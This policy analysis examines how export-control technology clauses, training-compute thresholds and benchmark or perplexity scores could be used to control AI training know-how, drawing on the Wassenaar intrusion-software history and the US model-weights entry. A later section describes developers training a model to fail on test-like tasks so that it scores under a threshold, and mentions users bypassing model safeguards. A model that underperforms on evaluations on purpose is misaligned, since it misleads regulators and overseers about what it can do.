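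Unusually, the controls cover the systems and software used to create, deliver or operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The technology clause therefore relies on a defined term rather than a controlled product. The computer entries are similar, in that Wassenaar members control computers with an Adjusted Peak Performance above 70 Weighted TeraFLOPS but control the technology for developing or producing computers above 24. A technology clause has to describe a product, but that product can be uncontrolled, or controlled less strictly than the technology. Governments could use the same structure for AI to restrict training methods while letting companies sell access to the finished models abroad.

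The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015) proposed the United States' version. Exporters would have needed a licence for every destination except Canada, with almost no licence exceptions. The Bureau said the controlled technology would include "proprietary research on the vulnerabilities and exploitation of computers". The proposal also covered products for penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own or a client's network to find weaknesses.

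Licensing officials would have favoured some exports, such as those to most foreign subsidiaries of US companies and to the governments of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. But they would have refused by default anything that had or supported "zero-day" capabilities, which exploit flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. They could also have required applicants to hand over the relevant source code. The Bureau said it did not know how the rule would affect business. It asked companies how many licences they would need for foreign staff, and whether the rule would harm legitimate security research.

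Suppose a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a phone made by a South Korean company and writes a short program to prove that an attacker could use it. The program defeats the phone's protections and runs outside instructions, so it fits the definition of intrusion software. The explanation of how it works is unpublished research on exploitation. Under the proposal, the researcher would have needed a licence to send that explanation to the manufacturer, or to discuss it with an Indian colleague at the next desk. Posting it on an open website would have needed no licence, because published information is outside the regulations, but would have revealed the flaw to attackers before the manufacturer could fix it.

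Security researchers objected strongly. Bratus (2015), a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, told the Bureau that the wording was overbroad and vague, and would damage American cyber-defence companies and his own research. Bratus thought the answers to common questions that the Bureau published after the proposal resolved neither problem. Arent Fox's *Tech Industry Objects to Potential BIS Rule Change to Cybersecurity Items* recorded industry objections to the rule's scope, its near-global licence requirement and the extra information applicants would have to supply. Civil-society groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, submitted joint comments, which EFF (2015) posted online.

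The complaint about breadth was well founded. People defending computers often have to build an attack to show that a flaw is real, so they need much of the same know-how as attackers. A definition based on what the software does can't separate the two groups, and explanatory guidance could not fix that unless the definition changed.

The Wassenaar members later renegotiated the controls. The 2022 list contains three important changes:

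- **The tools.** The earlier text covered products for the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software. The new text covers "generation, command and control, or delivery". This removes products that merely communicate with such software, which could have included some used to study it. The drafter still relies on "specially designed or modified", so exporters still have to judge what a product was made for.
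- **Software updates.** An update tool also delivers code that changes how a device behaves. The new text exempts tools that only provide updates, if the device's owner or administrator authorises the update and the result is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool.
- **The know-how.** The technology controls no longer apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". The second of these means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair. Governments keep the right to check that exporters are complying.

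The researcher in Texas can now report the flaw to the phone's manufacturer without a licence. The exemption does not apply if the researcher sends the same explanation to a foreign company that wants to buy ways into phones. This difference is sensible, but it depends entirely on the recipient and the purpose. Cases in between are less clear. A lecturer who teaches the technique to a private class abroad is not reporting a flaw to anyone who can fix it, even if every student works in defence.

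The United States adopted its rule in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. The 2015 proposal had offered almost no exceptions, but US regulations now include a licence exception for cybersecurity items, called ACE. It depends partly on the type of government customer. The Bureau's definitions class local police forces and national statistics offices as "less sensitive", and national intelligence agencies, armed forces and research laboratories as "more sensitive". The exception lets defenders share more without a licence, but exporters now have to classify their customers as well as their technology.

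A drafter working on AI could copy the structure of these controls more easily than their exemptions. Security work includes a recognisable harmless act, telling someone about a flaw so that they can fix it. Training know-how has no obvious equivalent, because training a better model is often both the use governments fear and the use they want to permit. An exemption for reporting safety faults in AI models would come closest. It would be worth having, but would leave most ordinary research conversations subject to the controls.

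### Quantum computers and transistors

Technology clauses work better when they depend on something physical. In 2024 the United States added entries on quantum computers and on gate-all-around transistors, an advanced design for the switches in a chip. In this design, the gate, which controls the current flowing through the transistor's channel, surrounds that channel. US regulations and the Wassenaar list both define this type of transistor by that structure.

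An engineer can tell whether a chip has gate-all-around transistors by examining it, regardless of who buys the chip or how large the factory is. A manufacturer with only the older process steps cannot make these transistors just by running more machines. The steps that produce the surrounding gate are therefore peculiarly responsible for the controlled characteristic, while the steps shared with older transistors are not. These gate-forming steps are much closer to the Bureau's 400 MHz example than an AI training recipe is, because an AI developer can often make up for a missing training method with more computing power. A quantum computer is also a physical machine whose properties a laboratory can measure.

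European governments have taken a similar approach. The EU added controls on quantum systems and semiconductors in November 2025, and Cooley's *EU Issues 2025 Update to Dual-Use Control List* (2025) warned companies that some research and development could be controlled for the first time. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates Dual-Use Control List* explains that the update was the first to include items the international regimes had not agreed on, which the EU puts in a separate "500" series. The United Kingdom planned similar entries for December. EMSNow's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* attributes these separate lists to Russia's vetoes of new Wassenaar listings since 2022. Russia could also veto an international entry for AI know-how, so the first versions would probably be national.

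The 2024 US entries also had special rules for foreign staff, because the deemed export rule applies to conversations with them. An entry for AI know-how would raise the same problem, since foreign nationals make up a substantial portion of the US AI workforce in key technical fields, according to Just Security.

Companies that handle controlled technology often use a "technology control plan", which restricts access to certain information, logs who uses it, and provides for staff screening, training and regular audits. Universities, national laboratories and defence companies already have such plans. They work best when the company can identify the controlled information in advance, as when a chip maker marks the documents for a particular process step. But an AI company may not learn which of its many experiments produced a "required" method until the model has finished training, and by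 then the whole team will have discussed it.

### Whether AI has a suitable parent item

The Wassenaar list includes the "neural computer", a device designed to mimic the behaviour of neurons, and the technology controls in the same category extend to it. The definition covers only devices whose hardware can change the weights and number of their connections based on earlier data. Developers normally train language models on general-purpose or AI chips and make those changes in software, so their training recipes are not technology for neural computers.

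AI chips and the computers that contain them are also listed, and are easy to measure. A "technology" clause tied to these items can cover knowledge of how to design and make chips. It can't cover knowledge of how to train a model, because a better data mixture, for example, has no effect on a chip's rated speed.

The remaining candidate for the listed item is the model itself. The US entry for model weights, 4E091, which the Bureau's definitions still referred to in August 2026, is in the technology group. The general clause in 4E001 covers technology for listed equipment and software, so it would not automatically cover the know-how behind the weights, even if officials enforced 4E091. A drafter would have to write a separate clause for that know-how and choose a measurable property of the model for the "required" test to refer to.

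## Definitions based on training compute

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute when they needed a numerical threshold for the most advanced AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵ operations, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used 10²⁶. In January 2025 the United States added the 10²⁶ threshold to its export control list. That entry covered only the weights of finished models, but a drafter could use the same number in a clause on know-how.

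### Counting the operations

A language model learns from text that software has split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token the model makes a prediction, and the training program then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers usually estimate the total arithmetic with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters (the weights and other values that the model learns) and D is the number of tokens.

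The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule that created the US entry, shows where the 6 comes from in the simplest case, a single layer that connects each of I inputs to each of O outputs. The layer has N = I × O weights. To make a prediction, the computer multiplies each input by a weight and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per weight, or 2N operations. It then works backwards to calculate how the error depends on each weight and each input, which takes another 4N. The total is 6N operations for each piece of data and 6ND for the whole data set.

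A model with 400 billion parameters and 42 trillion training tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations.

If 50,000 chips each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, this run would take about 58 days. Training on 41 trillion tokens would take 9.84 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the US threshold.

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N in the formula should count only the parameters used per token. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 100 billion per token would need about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train on the same 42 trillion tokens. That is a quarter of what the first model needs, even though this model has five times as many parameters.

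Deciding which operations belong in the total is harder. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes a disagreement over whether a threshold should count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, or also later improvements and even the model's use. The choice matters a great deal for reinforcement learning. Suppose a 100-billion-parameter model writes 10 trillion tokens of attempted answers, and the developer trains it on the best tenth. Writing the attempts needs only the prediction step, so it takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations. Training on the best trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³. A total that left out the attempts would therefore miss most of the arithmetic in this stage.

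### The entry for model weights

Entry 4E091 covered the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, this was roughly double the compute used to train the most advanced models at the time, so the entry would not have affected any existing model.

Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights anywhere in the world. The Bureau of Industry and Security would have presumed approval for 18 favoured destinations, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, and refusal for everywhere else. A licence exception covered companies headquartered in the favoured destinations if they stored the weights securely. The rule also applied to models trained abroad on chips subject to US controls.

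The entry counted pre-training and all later training, but not data collection and curation. It counted every operation equally, whereas the chip entry, 3A090, gives more weight to arithmetic on longer numbers.

A technical note covered training data generated by other models, as in distillation, where a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". If more than ten percent of the student's training operations involved unpublished data from one teacher, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the student's total. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train the teacher as well.

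Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, uses 2 × 10²⁴ to generate data with it, and trains a student model on that data with 10²⁵. These add up to a total of 1.02 × 10²⁶ for the student, so the student falls within the entry and the teacher does not, even though the teacher is probably the better model.

The notes are unclear about reinforcement learning. An official could treat a model's attempted answers either as a step in its training, which always counts, or as data written by an earlier version of the model, which counts only above the ten percent share.

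#### Published models and further training

The entry excluded any model whose developer had published the weights. It also excluded models built from published weights, unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. A company could therefore take a published model trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, train it with another 2 × 10²⁵ and keep the result secret without the new model becoming controlled.

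Even this numerical limit was unclear. The Bureau's introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵ instead of 2.5 × 10²⁵. The entry also did not specify whether the 25 percent was of the original model's training compute or of the total. Perkins Coie reads it as the total, but the rule's guidelines for data centres, in the copy in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, set a similar limit at 25 percent of the original model's training compute. For a published model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the company could add 5 × 10²⁵ if the limit is based on the original training, and about 6.7 × 10²⁵ if it is based on the total.

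#### The adjustment for the strongest open model

Another exclusion would have raised the threshold as published models improved. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a secret model weaker than one they could download. Officials would identify the most advanced published model using a combination of common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). They would then estimate how many operations a developer would need to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. The entry did not cover models trained with fewer operations than this estimate.

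If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a secret model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ would not be controlled. If researchers later published a method that cut the requirement to 2 × 10²⁶, the threshold would stay at 3 × 10²⁶. Under the entry, the threshold could not fall as methods improved, because the Bureau wanted developers to be able to rely on it. Exporters could classify their own models using official guidance or ask the Bureau to do it.

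This exclusion is flawed because the estimate assumes that developers use published methods, and a company with good secret methods can do much better. If its methods make each operation twice as productive, a model it trains with 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations would perform like one that needed 5 × 10²⁶ with published methods. That model would be stronger than any published model but still fall outside the entry. The models most likely to escape control this way are therefore those that depend most on secret know-how.

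### Why the entry left out methods

The Bureau said it chose to control weights and chips because basic architectures and supporting code are often public, and where they are not, reverse-engineering them may be much easier than training new weights. It reasoned that a country that obtained the architecture and code still could not use the model without its weights, and would need thousands of advanced chips to train its own.

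The point about architectures and code is reasonable for basic designs but not for secret improvements. The Bureau itself acknowledged that "proprietary algorithmic advances" let companies with secret models get more advanced capabilities from the same computing resources, and gave this as one reason published models lagged behind.

The point about chips is stronger, since a training method is useless without chips to run it on. But a shortage can be partial, and a developer with half the chips it needs could make up the difference with a method that doubles what each chip achieves. Controls on chips make such a method more valuable to the targeted countries, which is a reason to worry about know-how as well.

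The rule mentioned know-how once, in its security guidelines for data centres abroad whose operators wanted approval to receive large numbers of chips. The text that AGORA reproduces required these operators to give "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" the same high level of protection as advanced model weights, but did not define the techniques. Vague wording does less harm in a security guideline than in a control list, because an operator who is unsure about a file can protect it, while an exporter has to apply for a licence or risk breaking the law by sending it.

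### From adoption to rescission

The Bureau issued the rule on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, and gave most companies until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule (Kirkland, 2025) and told officials not to enforce it in the meantime.

The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the earlier rule eighteen months later, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about foreign companies' use of chips in overseas data centres. The Bureau stated that nobody had ever enforced the earlier rule. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and removed entry 4E091 from the control list. It kept a few parts of the earlier rule, including a licence exception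 for companies that manufacture advanced chips.

This history provides little evidence about whether compute works as a control parameter, because there were no licensing decisions or penalties under 4E091 to show whether companies could count operations consistently. The withdrawal doesn't show that counting failed, either. Morrison Foerster describes protests from industry and US allies about the impact of the whole rule, which included a worldwide licensing system for chips.

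### The debate over compute thresholds

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). According to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), they argue that compute is a good initial filter for finding general-purpose models that deserve closer scrutiny. Compute correlates with a model's capabilities and potential risks, and it is easier to quantify than other inputs. Parameter count correlates with compute, but Heim and Koessler consider compute easier to monitor, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety*.

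Developers also know roughly how much compute a model will use in advance, because they set a compute budget. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that a threshold can therefore trigger a risk assessment before a training run begins. The threshold also exempts most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford runs of this size, and only once or twice a year.

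Knowing early that a model is covered would be especially useful in a control on know-how. With a compute threshold, a company would know on the first day of a project that the planned model was covered, and could restrict access to the documents from then on. If the entry were based on a test score instead, the company might not discover that its methods are controlled until it tests the finished model.

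The main criticism is that compute is a poor guide to risk. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In defending the 10²⁶ threshold, the Bureau cited a general consensus that more compute goes with better performance, but only "given a fixed model architecture". Developers change the architecture, the data and much else between models, and a control on know-how would be meant to cover those changes.

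Both sides of this dispute have good evidence. The "secret sauce" study found that compute drives most frontier progress, which supports Heim and Koessler, but a compute threshold is least informative about the smaller, cheaper models where better techniques matter most.

Officials also have to take the developer's word for the total. A buyer can measure a chip's speed, but a file of model weights doesn't show how long the model trained. Someone with the file can count the parameters to get N, but still needs the developer's records to find D. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing compute rules rely on self-reported figures, and that none of the jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to check them. Developers might also avoid a threshold through distillation or by splitting a training run between organisations.

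*Beyond Training* (2026) compares governments' existing compute thresholds and finds that none creates an obligation based on inference, the computing a model does when people use it. It concludes that training compute remains a useful screen for potentially powerful models, but cannot be used to govern them after training.

There is no agreement on where to set a training compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals for international agreements that would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Any fixed threshold covers more models each year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that 81 models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by the end of 2028.

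Heim and Koessler's case for using training compute as an initial filter is convincing, because a harmless model that is wrongly flagged only goes through an unnecessary review. Crossing the compute threshold in entry 4E091 would have had a heavier consequence, a presumption of refusal for exports to most countries. The argument for an initial filter does not by itself justify that.

### A compute clause for know-how

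A drafter who wanted to cover training methods could combine the compute threshold with the standard technology clause:

*"Technology" "required" for the "development" or "production" of an artificial intelligence model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.*

This clause sets the controlled level as a number of operations, so the know-how that best fits the "required" test is the engineering that keeps a very large training run going. Suppose a company's 50,000 chips fail so often that its runs never exceed 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a new recovery system lets them pass 10²⁶. That system is clearly "required", much like the production steps that took a product past 400 MHz in the Bureau's example.

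An algorithmic insight has the opposite effect. Suppose a model needs 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, and a researcher finds a way to get the same results with half as many. The new model needs only 8 × 10²⁵ and falls outside the clause, although it is just as capable. The company might instead use the insight to train a better model with the full 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That model would be controlled, but the insight would not be what took it past the threshold. On a strict reading, the clause therefore covers know-how for using more computing power but not insights that reduce how much a model needs.

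#### Replacing "required" with "used"

The drafter could try to fix this by covering any unpublished information *used* to train a model above the threshold. The clause would then cover the researcher's insight once a company had used it in a large enough run. It would also cover the minor tools and notes that a broad reading of "required" would include, even the program that draws the company's progress charts. If a company trained a model with 10²⁶ operations on badly filtered data and got a weak result, the clause would cover that recipe too.

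Entry 4E091 exempted most conversations with foreign staff from the deemed export rule if their employer had its headquarters in the United States or one of the favoured destinations. The same exemption for know-how would remove much of the daily burden of such a broad clause, because a Californian company could hold research meetings without checking everyone's nationality. The company would still need a licence before an engineer could send the methods to a firm abroad, and it would still have to decide which documents it could share with foreign suppliers, universities and customers.

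#### Insights from small experiments

Replacing "required" with "used" would not solve the timing problem. Researchers often try an idea on a small model first. Training a one-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, about a millionth of the threshold. If the idea works, the researcher may describe it in a message the same afternoon, months before anyone uses it to train a model above the threshold.

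Relying on the term "development" would help in some cases, because it includes design research. A company already planning a large model could hardly deny that the experiment was part of developing it. But a start-up with a few hundred chips and no such plans could make the same discovery and send it anywhere without a licence. The two companies might send identical messages, so an official would have to ask about the sender's plans to know whether a licence was needed.

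#### Distillation

Training a student model may take only 8 × 10²⁴ operations, so a clause that counted just those operations would not cover the methods for making it. The drafter could copy the technical note in 4E091 and add the operations used to train the teacher model. This works if the same company trained both models and kept careful records.

The technical note leaves several gaps, however. A developer who buys answers from a competitor's model usually doesn't know how many operations were used to train it, so they can't calculate the total. If the teacher model's weights are public, its training doesn't count. A developer could also use the teacher model's answers only in a final stage that takes up five percent of the training operations, which is below the ten percent limit. Even a stage that short can have a large effect on how the finished model behaves.

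#### Computing power at the point of use

Developers can improve a model's answers without further training, for example by letting it reason for longer or by generating many answers and choosing the best. For a 400-billion-parameter model, each token of output takes about 8 × 10¹¹ operations. A 1,000-token answer takes about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and an answer with 100,000 tokens of reasoning takes about a hundred times as many. The model's training compute is the same in both cases.

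A method for choosing the best of many answers can therefore be very valuable without being a training method. The clause would not cover such a method when applied to a model below the threshold. It might not cover the method for a model above the threshold either, because the method plays no part in developing or producing that model. Adding "use" to the clause would not help, because the Bureau applies that term only to information covering all six activities in its definition. A drafter could name "operation" separately, but the clause would then also cover ordinary instructions for running the model.

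#### Choosing companies instead of methods

Compute thresholds are better for identifying which companies have valuable know-how than for identifying the know-how itself. Regulators often use them this way. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes thresholds as a way to decide which organisations must meet which obligations, and as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure. A government could, for example, require every developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations to protect its proprietary techniques, much as the data-centre guidelines did, without anyone having to work out which technique produced which result. Such a duty would make theft harder, but a company could still choose to send its methods abroad, so the government would need a separate export control to prevent that.

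## Definitions based on model performance

Governments worry about advanced AI models because of what the models can do, such as break into computer networks. Training compute measures those abilities only indirectly. Drafters could instead control models that reach a set score on a test of the ability itself. If a developer found a way to train an equally capable model with fewer operations, the model might fall below a compute threshold but would still reach the score, so the entry could cover both the model and the training method.

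A performance score would also give the entry a numerical limit. Aitel, who founded a computer security company, argues in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI* that good export controls have such limits, for example one that allows chips made at 15 nanometres and stops those made at 7. Aitel contrasts this with a US entry of January 2020 on software for training neural networks to find objects in aerial images, which contains no numbers. The entry lists four functions, and Aitel considers three of them, including a graphical user interface, ordinary steps in almost any machine-learning project. The same code could also process medical images without falling under the entry.

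A model's score is less reliable than a chip's rating, which depends only on the chip's design. To score a model, someone has to choose the tasks, supply the tools, decide how long the model may work and grade the results. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, calls this whole process "evaluation" and points out that rules based on AI capabilities rely on accurate evaluations.

No one can calculate a model's theoretical maximum performance the way exporters calculate a chip's. Developers can only try different setups and see which performs best.

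### A draft entry

An entry for know-how might read:

*"Technology" "required" for the "development" or "production" of an artificial intelligence model that scores 60 percent or more on Test T.*

Before two people could apply this and get the same answer, a technical note would have to settle at least five things:

- which version of the test counts, since test makers correct errors and replace questions;
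- which tools the model may use, including any software that stores its earlier work;
- how much the tester may spend on each task;
- whether the tester switches off the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses every hacking task scores zero even if it could do them all;
- who runs the test and who holds the questions.

The spending limit can affect a score as much as the model does. Suppose a model succeeds on 10 percent of its attempts at each task, and a program can check whether an attempt worked. The model scores about 10 percent with one attempt per task, but with 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. The draft entry would cover this model on the larger budget but not the smaller one. Real gains are usually lower, because a model fails some tasks on every attempt.

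For export control, a model's score without safeguards is more relevant than its score with them. A test with safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model, but a thief with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, US officials acted against two models by name in June 2026 after learning that users could bypass their safeguards.

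### One model with many scores

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, depend heavily on the setup. When the ARC Prize foundation launched the test in March 2026, the best models scored under 1 percent. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of changing the "harness", the software that connects a model to a test. One setting kept the model's reasoning from earlier steps, and the other compressed long histories so that the model could keep working. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new harness.

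ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a later model with two harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" also preserves its internal reasoning between steps. ARC Prize varied the reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, and recorded the cost of the whole test.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
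|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

With a threshold of 60 percent, the draft entry would cover GPT-6 Astra in five of these eight tests. A spending limit of $30,000 on the standard harness would exclude the three lowest scores and leave the highest, because with more reasoning effort the model finished the games in fewer moves and the test cost less. A drafter might expect a tight budget to keep scores down.

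The gap between harnesses persisted in the next version. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on ARC Prize's standard harness, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it reached 100 percent only with an adapter. The standard harness makes it easier to compare models from different companies, while the adapter comes closer to showing what a well-equipped user could achieve. A control list would probably need the adapter result, which is harder to standardise because each company's model may need its own adapter.

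The score also depends on who chooses the setup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for the earlier model, reported the 99.9 percent score. A company selling a model naturally prefers the higher score, but if it had to apply for a licence above 60 percent, it would have a reason to prefer the harness that gave 59.3. Exporters usually classify their own products, so the entry would have to prescribe the setup in detail or require an official laboratory to test every borderline model.

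### When a test stops telling models apart

Even a carefully specified test may be useful for only a short time. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, was about 5 percent when it launched in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch had also declared the tier saturated by then, meaning scores were too close to the maximum to show further progress.

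MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, took longer to reach the same point. Understanding AI traces the best scores from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 86.4 percent for GPT-4 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, after which companies stopped reporting them. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93 percent. By 2023, GPT-4 had passed 80 percent, a threshold that a drafter in 2020 might have considered safely high.

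As more models passed the threshold, an entry for models would cover more and more of them, but an entry for know-how could cover less and less of what it was meant to protect. Once public methods alone could reach the threshold, secret methods could fail the "required" test, much as they could when extra computing power did the same job. Secret methods might still count as technology for exceeding the threshold, but a model that already scores 98 percent has almost no room to improve, so a valuable new method might not change the score at all.

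An index that combines many tests would last longer. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes one that uses item response theory, a method for placing models and tests on the same scale. In a common form of the method, a model's expected score on a test is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. If a = 1, two models whose capabilities are 3 and 5 units above a test's difficulty score about 95 and 99 percent, so they look nearly equal. On a test 4 units harder, they score about 27 and 73 percent. The index can use the harder test to separate these models and the easier one for weaker models, without requiring every model to take every test.

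However, exporters could not calculate the index from one test of their own. They would need difficulty estimates for all the tests, and new results can change those estimates. A model near the threshold might cross it because someone else released a model. Officials could freeze the scale on a set date, but would then have to decide how to add harder tests.

### Lowering a score on purpose

A chip maker that wants a lower rating generally has to sell a slower chip. AI developers have more ways to lower a model's rating, and some are legitimate. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, compared with 33 percent for its predecessor.

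An entry with a threshold of 85 percent on that test would cover the version with the cyberattack material but not the version that Moonshot released. This makes some sense for the models themselves, because the released version is worse at hacking. It makes much less sense for know-how, because most of the training recipe would presumably be the same for both versions, and a recipient could put the missing material back. Under the "required" test, the entry might then cover only the cyberattack material, since that is what took the score past 85. Some of that material could already be public, while the general methods that raised the scores of Moonshot's models from 33 to 81 percent would fall outside the entry.

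A less scrupulous developer could train a model to fail on tasks that resemble the test. Secret questions would make this harder. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, told US agencies to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, according to the America First Policy Institute. The process determines which models fall within a voluntary scheme for government testing. An export control entry could use the same results, but exporters could then no longer check a product against the list alone, which is much of the advantage of a numerical threshold.

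### The perplexity proposal

In late 2026 two leading developers discussed a measure that needs no test questions. "Perplexity" is a score for how well a model predicts text. For each token in a passage, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_T, the average loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) / T

and perplexity is e^L. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4. On average it is as uncertain as someone choosing between four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity.

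Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed this as a shared measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He published OpenAI's figures, which Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, summarises as a fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to under 0.8 for the newest models. These figures are logarithms, like L in the formula, since perplexity itself can't go below 1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

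On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing that AI developers agree on limits to how capable their models become relative to people. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough. The post gave no figure for the first limit, and Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that it also did not say who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. The proposal concerned the models that companies build, not export control lists, but a drafter looking for a control parameter might be tempted to borrow its measure of capability relative to people.

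Perplexity has two advantages for that purpose. It still shows differences between models that score close to 100 percent on older tests. Like a test score, it also stays the same when a company finds a way to train an equally good model with less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a staff member of METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason.

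#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on it. Loss does not capture what a model gains from reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test. A limit on loss would also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be riskier.

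The first objection is the most serious for a control on know-how. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, according to Kaplan, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Under an entry based on perplexity, the methods behind that gain would not count as "required", because they barely affect perplexity. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so the entry could cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

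Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses. Ivanov fitted a line predicting capability from perplexity and release date for 19 reasoning models with published weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year at the frontier for published models. The plausible range for this share is wide, from 35 to 75 percent, and Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to secret models. Even at 35 percent, a control list entry based on perplexity would miss a great deal of valuable know-how.

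Kaplan's third objection is weaker for export controls. A control list entry would only stop a company from sending the relevant technology to certain places without a licence. The company could still train a model with a low perplexity, so it would have much less reason to change how it trains.

#### Comparing companies

Perplexity also depends on how a company divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If one company's software splits the passage into 120 tokens and the other's splits it into 160, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75, so the second model looks better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that differences in tokenization would make Anthropic's models appear closer to a fixed limit than OpenAI's. An official could easily correct for this by dividing the total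 loss by the number of characters instead. Choosing the text is harder, because companies measure loss on their own private collections of text. An export entry would need a common text that no developer had trained on, and somebody would have to keep it secret and replace it regularly.

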